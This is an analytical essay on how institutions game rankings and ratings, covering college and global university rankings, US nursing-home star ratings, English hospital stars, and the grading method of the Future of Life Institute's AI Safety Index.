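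In September 2023, U.S. News made what it called "the most significant methodological change in the rankings' history", in a press release quoted by Georgetown University. The new method gave more weight to how well colleges serve poorer students and to what happens to graduates. It dropped class size and faculty degrees, the two indicators that Columbia had admitted getting wrong. U.S. News had also announced that it would stop relying on data supplied by colleges. Kelchen found that this was mostly true, but that faculty pay, the student-faculty ratio and the share of faculty who work full-time still came mainly from the colleges' own Common Data Sets. Thaddeus had found large discrepancies in Columbia's figures for the last two, which Columbia had never explained.

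Switching a ranking to government data makes it riskier for universities to supply a false figure and easier for outsiders to find one. But universities also supply the government's data. Columbia's figure of $3.1 billion for instruction spending was already in a federal filing, so the switch would not have corrected it.

One of the new indicators was the share of graduates earning more than $32,000 a year, which U.S. News took from a federal database. The government calculates earnings from tax records, so a college cannot misreport them, but it can still raise the share by admitting more engineering students and fewer music students. The 2027 edition, published in September 2026, added a factor for earnings by major, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking after 15 years* (2026). If that factor compares graduates within the same subject, it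 removes much of the reward for changing the mix of students. The edition uses 17 measures to rank more than 1,700 colleges, as MIT News' *The best colleges of 2027 have been revealed* notes. MIT replaced Princeton, which had ranked first for 15 years, but the formula changed in the same edition, so the new order is not good evidence that Princeton got worse or MIT got better.

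## Global university rankings: citations, affiliations and consulting

U.S. News relied on colleges to count their own classes and teachers. Rankings based on publication databases and opinion surveys should be harder to falsify, and three global university rankings use these sources to different degrees. QS, a company that also sells services to universities, and the British magazine Times Higher Education published a joint ranking until 2009 and now publish separate ones. ShanghaiRanking Consultancy publishes the third, which began at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2003.

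| Source of the figures | QS | Times Higher Education | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of academics or employers | 45% | 33% | None |
| Publications and citations | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals | None | None | 30% |
| Other | 30% | 27% | 10% |

The QS column adds up the weights in a handbook by QS (2025). *QS World University Rankings 2027* (Duke and da Silva Siqueira, 2026) reports that the company left its method unchanged this year, so those weights still apply. The next column does the same for the 17 indicators in Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2027* (2026). In both rankings, universities supply many of the figures in the last row, such as staff and student numbers. The Shanghai ranking does not ask universities for any data, so it is the best test of whether using outside data stops gaming.

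### Researchers with two employers

A fifth of the Shanghai score depends on how many of a university's researchers are on a list of Highly Cited Researchers. The data company Clarivate compiles the list each year, naming about 7,000 people who have each written several papers among the most cited 1% in their field. A university cannot add names to the list itself, but it can hire a listed researcher or pay one to name it as an employer. SIRIS Academic's *The affiliation game of Saudi Arabian higher education & research institutions* estimates that one extra listed researcher can raise a university by more than 100 places. The largest jumps are among lower-ranked universities with few listed researchers.

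In 2011, the journal *Science* reported that some Saudi universities paid prominent European and American scientists to name the universities as a second affiliation and visit for a few days a year, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Saudi universities suffer from purge of list of highly cited researchers*. The Shanghai ranking later stopped counting second affiliations. The number of researchers on the highly cited list who gave a Saudi institution as their second affiliation then fell from 129 in 2014 to 10 in 2020, while the number who gave one as their main affiliation rose from 27 in 2014 to 109 in 2022.

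Three quarters of those 109 researchers had a second affiliation abroad, compared with at most 13% of listed researchers in any other country SIRIS Academic examined. The consultancy also traced the histories of 139 researchers with a main affiliation in Saudi Arabia and a second one in any of eight other countries. About half had earlier listed the foreign institution as their main affiliation, then switched the two. Another 42% had put the Saudi university first since they first appeared on the list, and some of them may really have worked there.

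The practice became a scandal in 2023, when the University of Córdoba in Spain suspended Rafael Luque, a full-time employee, without pay for 13 years over his affiliation with a Saudi university. *El País* then reported that Saudi institutions had paid some listed researchers to switch affiliation without changing jobs. A scientist who works full-time in Spain but declares a Saudi university as the main employer is giving false data, even though the ranking gets it from Clarivate rather than the university. Using third-party data therefore prevents misreporting only if the third party checks what people tell it.

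At the time, Clarivate mostly relied on the researchers' word. Pendlebury replied for the company in *Clarivate statement on Highly Cited Researcher affiliations* that it asked everyone on the list to confirm their affiliations before publication, and that it supported universities that policed what their employees declared. The next list, in November 2023, had 76 researchers with a main affiliation in Saudi Arabia. King Abdulaziz University's count fell from 31 to 12. SIRIS Academic found in *A turning point for Saudi Arabian affiliations* that 52 of the previous year's Saudi-affiliated researchers were no longer on the list at all, but could not tell whether Clarivate had excluded them, their citations had fallen short, or they had asked to be left off.

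Clarivate then tightened its definition of a main affiliation. Its *Citations and stature* (2024) describes this as the place where a researcher lives and does most of their work, typically in a permanent post or on a long contract. Fellowships and honorary posts no longer counted towards an institution's total, and in complicated cases Clarivate began asking the institutions for evidence.

The November 2026 list includes 16 researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, or 70% of the Saudi total, according to Arab News' *KAUST tops Saudi universities with 16 researchers* (2026), which implies a total of about 23. The university's count has barely changed since 2022, when it was 15, but the count for the rest of the country has fallen from 94 to about 7. In 2022, few of the university's listed researchers had a second employer abroad, compared with 87% at the two Saudi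 institutions with the most listed researchers. This is strong evidence that many of the affiliations lost since then existed only on paper. However, Clarivate became stricter about suspicious citations over the same period, which probably explains some of the fall.

### Arranging papers and citations

Clarivate tightened its checks in response to citations that looked arranged, for example within a small circle of researchers who cite one another. Clarivate says it excluded about 300 candidates (4.5%) from the 2021 list and about 2,000 (23%) from the 2024 list. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* reports that the company excluded 2,400 in 2025, of whom 432 had published implausibly many papers. The company dropped mathematics altogether for two years. Mathematicians cite one another relatively rarely and work on many separate topics, so even a small group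 of colleagues can push its own papers to the top.

Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026) explains that the company keeps its exact thresholds secret because publishing them might encourage gaming. Secrecy makes it harder to aim just above a cut-off, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Clarivate applies the thresholds fairly.

Universities can also increase their counts by putting their names on more papers. Meho and Akl, in *Using Bibliometrics to Detect Unconventional Authorship Practices*, identified 16 universities whose research output grew more than 15 times as fast as the global average between 2019 and 2023. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that one of them increased its number of articles by nearly 1,500% in four years. Over the same period, the universities' researchers became less likely to be the first author, who in many fields is the person who did most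 of the work. The papers had more authors, more of those authors listed several affiliations, and more researchers published at an extreme rate. Meho and Akl (2025) found that these changes were far larger than those in the universities' own countries and at Caltech, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley.

Lokman Meho extended the search in a second study, *Gaming the Metrics?*. He started with the 1,000 institutions that publish the most and found 98 with extreme growth between 2018–2019 and 2023–2024. He then selected 18 where the share of papers with a first or corresponding author from the institution had fallen sharply. (The corresponding author handles questions about the paper and has often led the work.) Because he chose the 18 for this decline, the decline is not further evidence against them.

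A young university that joins large international projects would show some of the same signs as one that pays outsiders to add its name to their papers. Telling the two apart requires evidence beyond publication records about who did the work and who was paid. Meho and Akl told Retraction Watch that they meant their study as a starting point for a broader discussion.

A publication database prevents a university from inventing papers or citations, but the university can still buy or arrange real ones, which the database will record correctly. Rankers can reduce the reward by giving only partial credit for shared papers. For articles in *Nature* and *Science*, ShanghaiRanking's *Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU)* gives full credit to the corresponding author's institution, half to the first author's, a quarter to the next author's and a tenth to any others. ShanghaiRanking describes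 no such discount for its much larger count of indexed papers, which has the same weight in the ranking as the *Nature* and *Science* articles.

Meho also created the Research Integrity Risk Index (RI²), a rating meant to expose the problem. It combines three indicators: the share of a university's papers in journals that the main databases have removed for poor standards, its retracted articles per 1,000 publications, and the share of its citations that come from the university itself. An early version used only the first two, which Akkawi objected to in *Rethinking the RI² Index*, an opinion article in the *Oman Observer*.

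The index is itself a composite score, and by October 2025 its creator had published advice on how to improve a university's score. Meho (2025), in *From Risk to Resilience*, concedes that the indicators do not capture every aspect of research integrity. Some ways to improve a score would be harmful. For example, a university can reduce its retractions by discouraging staff from retracting papers they know to be wrong, rather than by supervising its research more carefully.

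### The rankers' defence

Times Higher Education responded to Meho's index in *Protecting the integrity of university rankings* (Baty, 2025). Baty said the magazine already excluded retracted papers and articles in delisted journals. He said it kept self-citations because scientists often have good reason to build on their own work, and removing them all would penalise some of the most original research. Papers per member of staff made up only 5.5% of the score, compared with 30% for measures of research quality. He also argued that using 17 indicators made manipulation "particularly tricky and highly unlikely".

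Many of the 17 indicators can rise together, so by Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition, the length of the list offers little protection against gaming. A university that arranges for its name to appear on hundreds of well-cited papers led by colleagues abroad can gain on papers per member of staff, all four measures of research quality, and international collaboration. Those six indicators make up 38% of the score.

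A year later, Times Higher Education went further, announcing in *Metric modifications will help maintain rankings quality* (2026) that the 2028 edition would cap self-citations and adjust the measures of research quality to protect the ranking from manipulation. A cap is a sensible compromise because it allows ordinary self-citation and limits what a university can gain from excess, but it does not address two universities agreeing to cite each other.

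### Votes between universities

Something similar had already happened in the magazine's reputation survey, in which academics name the universities they think are best at teaching and research. Caddow (2024), in *A vote for diversity*, explains that the magazine had capped votes from a university's own staff at 10% of that university's total. He acknowledged that the cap offered no protection if universities agreed to vote for each other.

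Five months later the magazine reported such a pattern in its separate ranking of Arab universities. *Reputation voting behaviour in the Arab University Rankings* (Watkins, 2024) reports that some universities' votes had risen sharply since the previous year. Three data scientists independently identified the same 21 universities in seven countries.

| Votes cast by | For the 21 | For other universities |
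|---|---|---|
| Academics at the 21 | 8,913 (81.8%) | 1,980 (18.2%) |
| Academics elsewhere | 1,515 (6.0%) | 23,635 (94.0%) |

About 85% of the votes the group received came from inside it. The researchers selected these universities because they voted for each other, so the table was bound to show some imbalance. Academics may also know neighbouring universities best. But the size and sudden growth of the imbalance are hard to explain without some coordination.

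The magazine cancelled every vote that the 21 had cast for one another. It did not remove them from the ranking or cancel their other votes, because their leaders might not have known what was going on, but it threatened harsher action next time. Watkins called the loss of some legitimate votes a minor penalty. If that is the worst penalty, a university that expects to escape detection even occasionally still has something to gain from trying.

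Reputation matters even more in the QS ranking, where it makes up 45% of the score. QS has asked universities to nominate people for its survey, whereas Times Higher Education chooses whom to invite. The rules allow universities to nominate friendly experts, whose good opinion may be sincere, but a university with a diligent rankings office can find more of them. Some years ago, QS was asked whether its academic survey was open to manipulation. It answered "no" and listed its checks. Duke and da Silva Siqueira say that QS has since added machine-learning checks and that its surveys are now better protected than ever.

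### Universities as the rankers' customers

QS also sells universities advertising, data and advice on how to improve. Like the World Bank with its paid advice to governments, it earns money from the organisations it rates. In a study that Inside Higher Ed reported in 2021, Igor Chirikov, a senior researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether this affects its rankings.

Chirikov studied the 28 Russian universities in the 2021 QS ranking. According to government procurement records, 22 of them had signed a total of 94 contracts for QS-related services since 2013, worth about $2.9 million. Between 2016 and 2021, universities with five or more contracts, roughly the top quarter by number of contracts, rose by an average of 191 places, while those with fewer or none rose by an average of 74.

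Frequent customers might have been improving faster anyway, so Chirikov checked how the same universities had done in the Times Higher Education ranking, which uses similar indicators. The two groups showed no significant difference there. He estimated from this comparison that the frequent customers had gained about 140 more places in the QS ranking than they would have without the contracts. The estimate is imprecise because it covers only 28 universities, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to about 265 places.

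He found a possible explanation in the self-reported ratio of staff to students, which then made up 20% of the QS score. The frequent customers' scores on this indicator rose by 14 points out of 100, enough to add 2.8 points to their total, while the other universities' scores did not improve. Neither Times Higher Education's figures nor the Russian government's showed a significant difference between the two groups. However, the estimated effect on the ratio was significant only at the 10% level.

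Chirikov suggests that QS staff may have accepted doubtful figures more readily from regular customers, perhaps without realising it. The contracts may also have taught universities how to present their numbers well under QS's definitions, which would be part of the service rather than favouritism. Chirikov argues that a university eager to climb rankings in general would have inflated its figures for Times Higher Education too. That does not rule out universities that cared mainly about QS and therefore both bought its services and worked harder on its form. The study shows that QS's frequent customers rose unusually fast in its ranking, but it cannot show that anyone at QS treated them differently.

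The same question applies to Times Higher Education as to QS. A study by Julien Jacqmin, summarised by IREG Observatory, found that universities that advertised in the magazine did better in its later rankings. The study did not establish whether the magazine favoured its advertisers or something else explained the link.

Rankers say internal procedures keep their consulting and advertising from influencing the results. They do not disclose which universities buy their services or how much those universities pay, so outsiders can rarely check. Chirikov could check because Russian law requires universities to publish their large contracts.

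## Nursing-home star ratings: measuring the misreporting and testing a repair

Outsiders caught Columbia and Temple because each had published something that contradicted its figures, but nobody knows how many other universities misreported. Researchers can estimate misreporting by American nursing homes because hospital bills provide a separate record. When a resident breaks a hip in a fall and goes to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, so there is a record of the fall even if the nursing home didn't report it.

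The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has rated about 15,000 nursing homes from one to five stars since December 2008. It had published separate indicators for a decade before that. According to *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*, CMS added the stars because Congress directed it to and because too much information can lead people to choose badly. After the launch, one-star homes lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6%, according to research cited in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016).

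### How three ratings become one

Under CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023), each home first gets separate stars for inspections, staffing and quality measures.

State inspectors visit unannounced about once a year and stay for several days. Each failing that could cause more than minimal harm adds 4 to 175 penalty points to a home's score, depending on how serious and widespread it is. CMS gives the latest round of inspections half the weight, the one before a third and the oldest a sixth, then ranks homes within each state. The best 10% get five stars, the worst 20% get one, and the rest are split evenly among two, three and four stars.

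The staffing stars depend on nursing hours per resident and staff turnover. The quality stars combine 15 indicators, such as the share of residents with bedsores or serious falls. Ten come from assessments that the home's own staff fill in, and five from Medicare bills.

CMS combines the three ratings by starting with the inspection stars, then adding one if the home has five stars for staffing or subtracting one if it has one star for staffing. It then does the same for the quality stars. The total can't go above five or below one, and a home with one star for inspections can gain only one more. The last column of the table below uses Han and colleagues' calculations to compare the average profits of California homes with different ratings between 2009 and 2013.

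| Inspection stars | Lowest possible overall | Highest possible overall | Extra profit per resident per day at the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | $4.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | $6.44 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | $3.63 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | None |

These are differences between homes, so they don't prove that a star causes the extra profit. Still, a home with middling inspections has the most to gain from its other two ratings. Five stars on both give it an overall rating that CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* describes as "much above average". On quality measures, two to four stars leave the total unchanged, and a fifth adds a whole star.

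### Which stars rose

Until 2018, homes reported their own staffing figures and most of the quality measures. Between 2009 and 2013, the share of homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40% to 60%, and staffing stars rose too. The share with four or five stars overall rose from 35% to 55%. Inspection stars stayed flat, but CMS grades inspections on a curve, so their distribution could hardly have changed, and this is weaker evidence of inflation than it looks. Homes might also have genuinely improved.

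Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, tested that possibility with data on 1,219 California homes, including patients' complaints to the state, using a method explained in their 2016 working paper. Inspection stars correlated at only about 0.2 with either of the self-reported ratings in the same year, and self-reported ratings correlated at −0.09 with the next year's inspections. Among homes with five stars overall, those with three inspection stars averaged 4.1 complaints, compared with 2.4 for those with five. Homes with three inspection stars that rose to five overall did not have significantly fewer complaints than similar homes whose overall rating did not change.

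This suggests that families could learn little from the extra stars. Homes with four inspection stars were an exception, because those that rose to five had significantly fewer complaints than those that did not. Complaints are not a fully independent check, though, because CMS counts the findings of complaint investigations in the inspection rating.

To estimate how many homes had inflated their ratings, Han and colleagues first picked out an "honest" group, whose overall stars had not risen above their inspection stars and who had few complaints. They used this group to predict the highest rating a home could plausibly have, given characteristics such as its size and ownership. Of the other 3,033 yearly records, 184 (6.1%) had a higher rating than predicted, or 379 (12.5%) with a looser statistical threshold. Chief Healthcare Executive reports a range of 6% to 8.5% for the published version.

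These figures are best used as a rough guide to which homes to audit. The honest group contains only homes that gained no stars, so the model will tend to predict low ratings. It may therefore flag a home that did hire more nurses. It will also miss a home that inflated its figures but stayed within the plausible range.

CMS provided another test when it changed the number of nursing hours needed for each star. *Under pressure* (Ody‐Brasier and Sharkey, 2019) found that homes at risk of losing a star then reported more staff, but bedsores, which more nursing should reduce, did not become less common. Ody‐Brasier and Sharkey could not prove that the reports were false, but they found little sign that bedsores had persisted because the homes hired too few people or the wrong ones.

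### Checking the reports against hospital bills

Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, used hospital records to check whether nursing homes had reported serious falls and severe pressure ulcers in their own assessments. Among Medicare patients whom homes had sent to hospital for these injuries between 2011 and 2017, the homes had reported 60.0% of 98,669 falls and 67.7% of 39,894 ulcer cases. About 70% of homes had reported less than 80% of their falls.

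Homes that reported their falls more fully had a lower rating for quality measures, but a slightly higher one overall.

| Average stars | Homes reporting the fewest falls | Homes reporting the most |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Staffing | 2.98 | 3.21 |
| Quality measures | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Overall | 3.08 | 3.22 |

Homes that reported falls more candidly did better on inspections and staffing, and worse only on the rating that used those reports. The pattern was less clear for ulcers, since the homes that reported most also had slightly worse inspection results.

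Much of this underreporting may be due to poor record-keeping. When Sanghavi and Chen averaged the results by state, states that reported more of their falls tended to report fewer of their ulcers, which one would not expect if some homes simply hid everything. But families who rely on the star ratings are misled either way. The 40% of falls that went unreported are also a far larger problem than the 6% of records that Han and colleagues flagged, because a home can leave out many falls without getting an implausibly high rating.

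### The *New York Times* investigation

In March 2021 *The New York Times* published an investigation of the whole system. The reporters analysed millions of payroll records, 373,000 inspection reports and the financial statements of more than 10,000 homes. They found that homes misreported data and that inspectors were lenient. At nearly 1,200 five-star homes, inspectors had found at least one problem involving potential abuse within three years. At one of these homes, in San Diego, inspectors concluded that a nursing assistant had raped a resident, but classed it as a failing that caused no actual harm. Under the 2023 rules that category carries 16 to 20 penalty points, whereas even an isolated case of immediate danger usually carries at least 50.

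Between 2017 and 2019, inspectors also cited an estimated 5,700 homes, more than a third of the total, for misreporting data on residents' well-being. Federal auditors did not then look more closely at those homes' other submissions, according to Advisory Board's (2021) summary of the investigation.

Some of the *Times*'s findings are open to dispute. It wrote that homes with five stars for quality were "nearly as likely to flunk in-person inspections as to ace them", in a passage that GoldenCare reposted. If flunking means one star and acing means five, those homes did better than chance, since CMS gives one star to twice as many homes as it gives five. The reporters also found that residents of five-star homes were about as likely to die of COVID-19 as those in one-star homes. After allowing for local risk and the characteristics of each home, Evans and colleagues (2022) found 15% fewer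 deaths among residents of five-star homes. A columnist in the trade publication McKnight's called the investigation sloppy and said the reporters had misunderstood the rating, but would have criticised the five-star system too.

### Payroll records replace the homes' own count

In April 2018 CMS began basing the staffing figures on daily hours that homes had to submit from their payroll. Previously, homes had reported their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection, and nobody verified it. Seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, and the average fell by 12%, according to KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’*. McKnight's reported that researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt found the same proportion in a year of records on 15,399 homes, with the largest gaps at for-profit homes.

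CMS discouraged the comparison because the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently. A trade association likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. Their objection was reasonable, because a home that expected an inspection could bring in extra nurses for two weeks and report them truthfully. The 12% therefore includes some real but temporary staffing and some changes of definition, along with whatever the homes made up. The distinction matters less to families, because the old figure overstated the usual level of care in all these cases.

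The star ratings changed much less than the staffing hours because CMS still graded staffing by comparing homes with one another. Many homes kept their stars even though their payroll records showed fewer staff.

A new penalty had more effect. In July 2018 CMS cut 1,387 homes to one star for staffing because they had gone seven or more days without a registered nurse, or had supplied no data or data it couldn't verify. KFF Health News' *1,400 Nursing Homes Get Lower Medicare Ratings Because Of Staffing Concerns* found that this lowered the overall rating of about half of them. Seventy-nine still had five stars overall. Under CMS's rules, a home with one star for staffing can have five overall only if it has five for both inspections and quality measures, because the star added for quality then makes up for the one lost for staffing.

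Even accurate payroll records can make a home's staffing look better than it is. Trinity Homes in North Dakota, one of the homes in the *Times* investigation, had five stars for staffing, but half of its nursing hours in 2019 came from administrators. The 2023 rules still counted nurses with administrative duties.

### Whether the gaming moved

Once staffing figures became harder to inflate, a home that wanted another star had more reason to work on its quality measures. Whether homes did so is unknown. Sanghavi and Chen's data show that underreporting was already widespread before the change, but they end in 2017, so they can't show whether it got worse afterwards. A proper test would compare how many falls homes reported before and after losing staffing stars in 2018.

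The payroll records did make another kind of gaming easier to see. Chen and Dillender (2025) used them in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* to follow homes day by day around inspections. On the peak day, the average home had 10.2 more nurse hours and 6.6 more nursing-assistant hours than usual. Homes also admitted 9% fewer patients and temporarily discharged 4% more, mostly to hospitals. Staffing and admissions returned to normal, or slightly below, as soon as the inspectors left.

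Oklahoma homes had done the same years before the payroll rule, so this was not a response to it. Huang and Hirth found that staffing there rose by 6.3% during inspections between 2007 and 2012. Among homes with worse patient outcomes, the increase grew from 5.0% to 7.9% after CMS introduced the stars, which suggests that the rating encouraged it. Non-profit homes in Oklahoma raised staffing more than for-profit ones, whereas Chen and Dillender found the opposite nationally.

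Inspection stars still gave patients some useful information. Sicker patients may end up in worse homes, so Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with patients who lived closer to a poorly rated one. Across 5.6 million cases, a stay in a home with above-median inspection ratings reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. The link was stronger among homes that added fewer staff for inspectors. If most homes temporarily improve by similar amounts for inspections, inspectors will overrate them all but still rank them in roughly the right order. Patients could then use the ratings to choose between two homes, but not to decide whether either is safe. The ratings also explained only about a tenth of the differences in homes' effects on mortality.

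### The rules up to 2026

CMS has since closed several gaps. Since July 2022, a home has needed five stars for staffing, rather than four, to earn an extra star overall. The agency also added weekend staffing and staff turnover to the rating that month. At first, if a home's turnover figures were missing or invalid, CMS scaled up its score on the other staffing measures, which could reward a home for having bad data. Suppose a home earned 215 of the 250 points for staffing levels and the minimum of 20 out of 130 for turnover. Its total of 235 would give it three stars. Without turnover data, it would have 215 × 380/250, or 327 points, and five stars. CMS announced that from April 2024, homes with missing or invalid turnover data would get the lowest turnover score.

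The turnover measures still leave out anyone who works fewer than 120 hours in 90 days. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, published in April 2026, warns that the measures miss a growing short-term workforce.

CMS also began auditing schizophrenia diagnoses in January 2023. One of the quality indicators is the share of long-stay residents on antipsychotic drugs, and it excludes people with schizophrenia, so a false diagnosis improves the figure. A home that fails the audit drops to one star for quality measures for six months, though CMS may be more lenient if the home admits the misreporting before the audit starts. Since January 2026 the agency has added insurance claims to the homes' own reports of antipsychotic use, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*. CMS may now be able to use those claims to detect prescriptions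 that a home left out of its assessments.

Every six months, CMS also raises the points needed for each quality star by half the average improvement. In LeadingAge Ohio's example, a home with 1,456 points earned five stars before July 2026 and four afterwards. The increases keep the top rating from becoming too common, but if part of the average improvement comes from exaggerated reports, a home that reports honestly can lose a star as a result.

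### Hospital stars in England

England's hospital star ratings suggest that a rating can produce real improvement and gaming at the same time. Between 2001 and 2005, the government gave each National Health Service trust (a public body that runs hospitals or ambulances in an area) between zero and three stars. The ratings depended heavily on waiting-time targets, and the chief executive of a zero-star trust could lose their job. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Long waits for planned operations also fell in England, while Wales, which had no star ratings, did not see the same improvement.

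Some trusts met the targets by other means. Ambulances waited outside emergency departments with patients on board until the hospital was confident it could treat them within four hours of arrival. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the figures.

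## The AI Safety Index: how its grades are made and what would raise them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has issued four editions of the AI Safety Index since December 2024. The index grades leading AI developers from A+ to F. Unlike CMS, which can send inspectors into nursing homes and demand their payroll records, FLI cannot compel developers to share information and relies mostly on what they choose to publish.

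The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July 2026 and covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. FLI gathers evidence on 37 indicators, partly from outside safety benchmarks and other groups' research, and sorts it into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover | Share of the total per indicator, if equal |
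|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents, military use | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published rules for managing severe risks | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability | 4.2% |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing | 4.2% |
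| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, public statements, lobbying | 1.7% |

The shares in the table are only a guide, because FLI sets no weights within a domain. Seven reviewers, mostly academics, read the evidence and give each company one letter grade per domain. A reviewer can let a single indicator decide the grade, and not every reviewer grades every domain. FLI then converts the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A and 3.0 for a B down to 0 for an F, with a plus or minus changing the value by about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

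| Company | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
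| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

### What a better grade is worth

Each domain makes up a sixth of the total, so raising the grade in any of them by a full letter adds 0.17 points. A company gains as much by going from D to C in Information Sharing, which may need only some disclosures and signatures, as by going from D to C in Existential Safety, which may need research that nobody has done yet.

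Because the six domains are weighted equally, high grades in most of them can also largely offset a very low grade in another. A company with an A in five domains and zero for Existential Safety would score 20/6, or 3.33, which is a B+. No company is near that position today.

Small changes matter most near a cut-off. FLI rounds down, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. (The report's text lists it as a C+ in one place.) If four reviewers graded one of OpenAI's domains and two of them had each marked it 0.3 higher, the domain score would have risen by 0.15 and the total by 0.025, enough for a C+. OpenAI had scored 2.31 in the December edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and received a C+. xAI's 0.65 is 0.05 below a D-, a gap it could close by going from D to D+ in a single domain.

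The lowest-scoring companies have the most easy points left to gain. If DeepSeek raised its Information Sharing grade from D- to OpenAI's B- and changed nothing else, its total would rise by about 0.33, from 0.47 to 0.80, which is enough to pass. Mistral could do the same and still fail, at 0.66. Anthropic already has a B+ for Information Sharing, so an A would add at most 0.12. It could gain about 0.33 by raising its Existential Safety grade from D+ to B+, but that would be far harder.

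### Possible moves and their likely cost

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants companies to respond to its grades. The web version of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) advises each company on how to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice would take much more than modest effort. For example, FLI tells OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's own safety advisers.

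FLI does not estimate what any step would cost. The order below, from cheapest to most expensive, is therefore a rough guess.

| Step | Where it could earn credit | Likely cost | When it would be a real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer FLI's survey | Information Sharing | Some staff time | If the answers are true and tell outsiders something new |
| Endorse FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence | Information Sharing | A public position the company may regret | If the company then holds back |
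| Sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI | Information Sharing | Legal work, then compliance | If the company does what the code asks |
| Publish a whistleblowing policy | Governance | Legal work | If staff can use it without retaliation |
| Publish the instructions and intended behaviour of a model | Information Sharing | Some loss of secrecy | If outsiders can check the model against them |
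| Pay for an independent audit | Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks | Fees, access and possible embarrassment | If the auditor is free to publish |
| Test whether a model helps people to cause harm | Risk Assessment | Expert staff and volunteers | If a bad result would change the release |
| Set numerical risk limits that bind managers | Safety Frameworks | Possible delays later | If nobody can quietly waive them |
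| Delay or stop a deployment | No indicator of its own | Lost revenue and ground to rivals | If the risk was real |

Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing together make up a third of the total, and a company can raise both largely by writing and publishing documents. One policy team could do much of this work while the engineers carried on as before, so under Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition, the length of the list gives little protection against gaming.

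But a document can be useful even if the company wrote it to raise its grade. Once a company has published a limit, its staff, journalists and regulators can see when the company exceeds it, much as Thaddeus could check Columbia's figures against its class directory. A company that signs a code may also find it embarrassing, or later illegal, to ignore it.

Holding back a model is the most expensive step and has the weakest link to the score. None of the 37 indicators specifically records whether a company has done it. Reviewers could give credit for it under risk treatment or existential safety strategy, but a company could not count on that. In the index's introduction, FLI cites Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, as an example of systems that companies thought too consequential to release without firm restrictions. FLI does not include those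 restrictions among the three achievements it credits to Anthropic.

FLI also leaves out some things because it cannot see them, such as how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft. If security and paperwork compete for the same budget, the Index gives a company some reason to favour the paperwork. This is the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described for teachers. (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who with Simon Zhuang proved the results on incomplete targets described earlier, was one of FLI's reviewers in 2025.)

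### Credit for answering FLI and agreeing with it

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern the company's dealings with FLI itself. One is whether it answered FLI's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and strong public support for it.

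There is a good case for rewarding survey answers, because FLI asks about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as who may investigate a whistleblower's complaint and what financial ties outside testers have to the company. FLI also publishes the answers in full. But marking a company down for not filling in the survey measures its cooperation with the rater, as it did when U.S. News marked down Reed College for not filling in its form.

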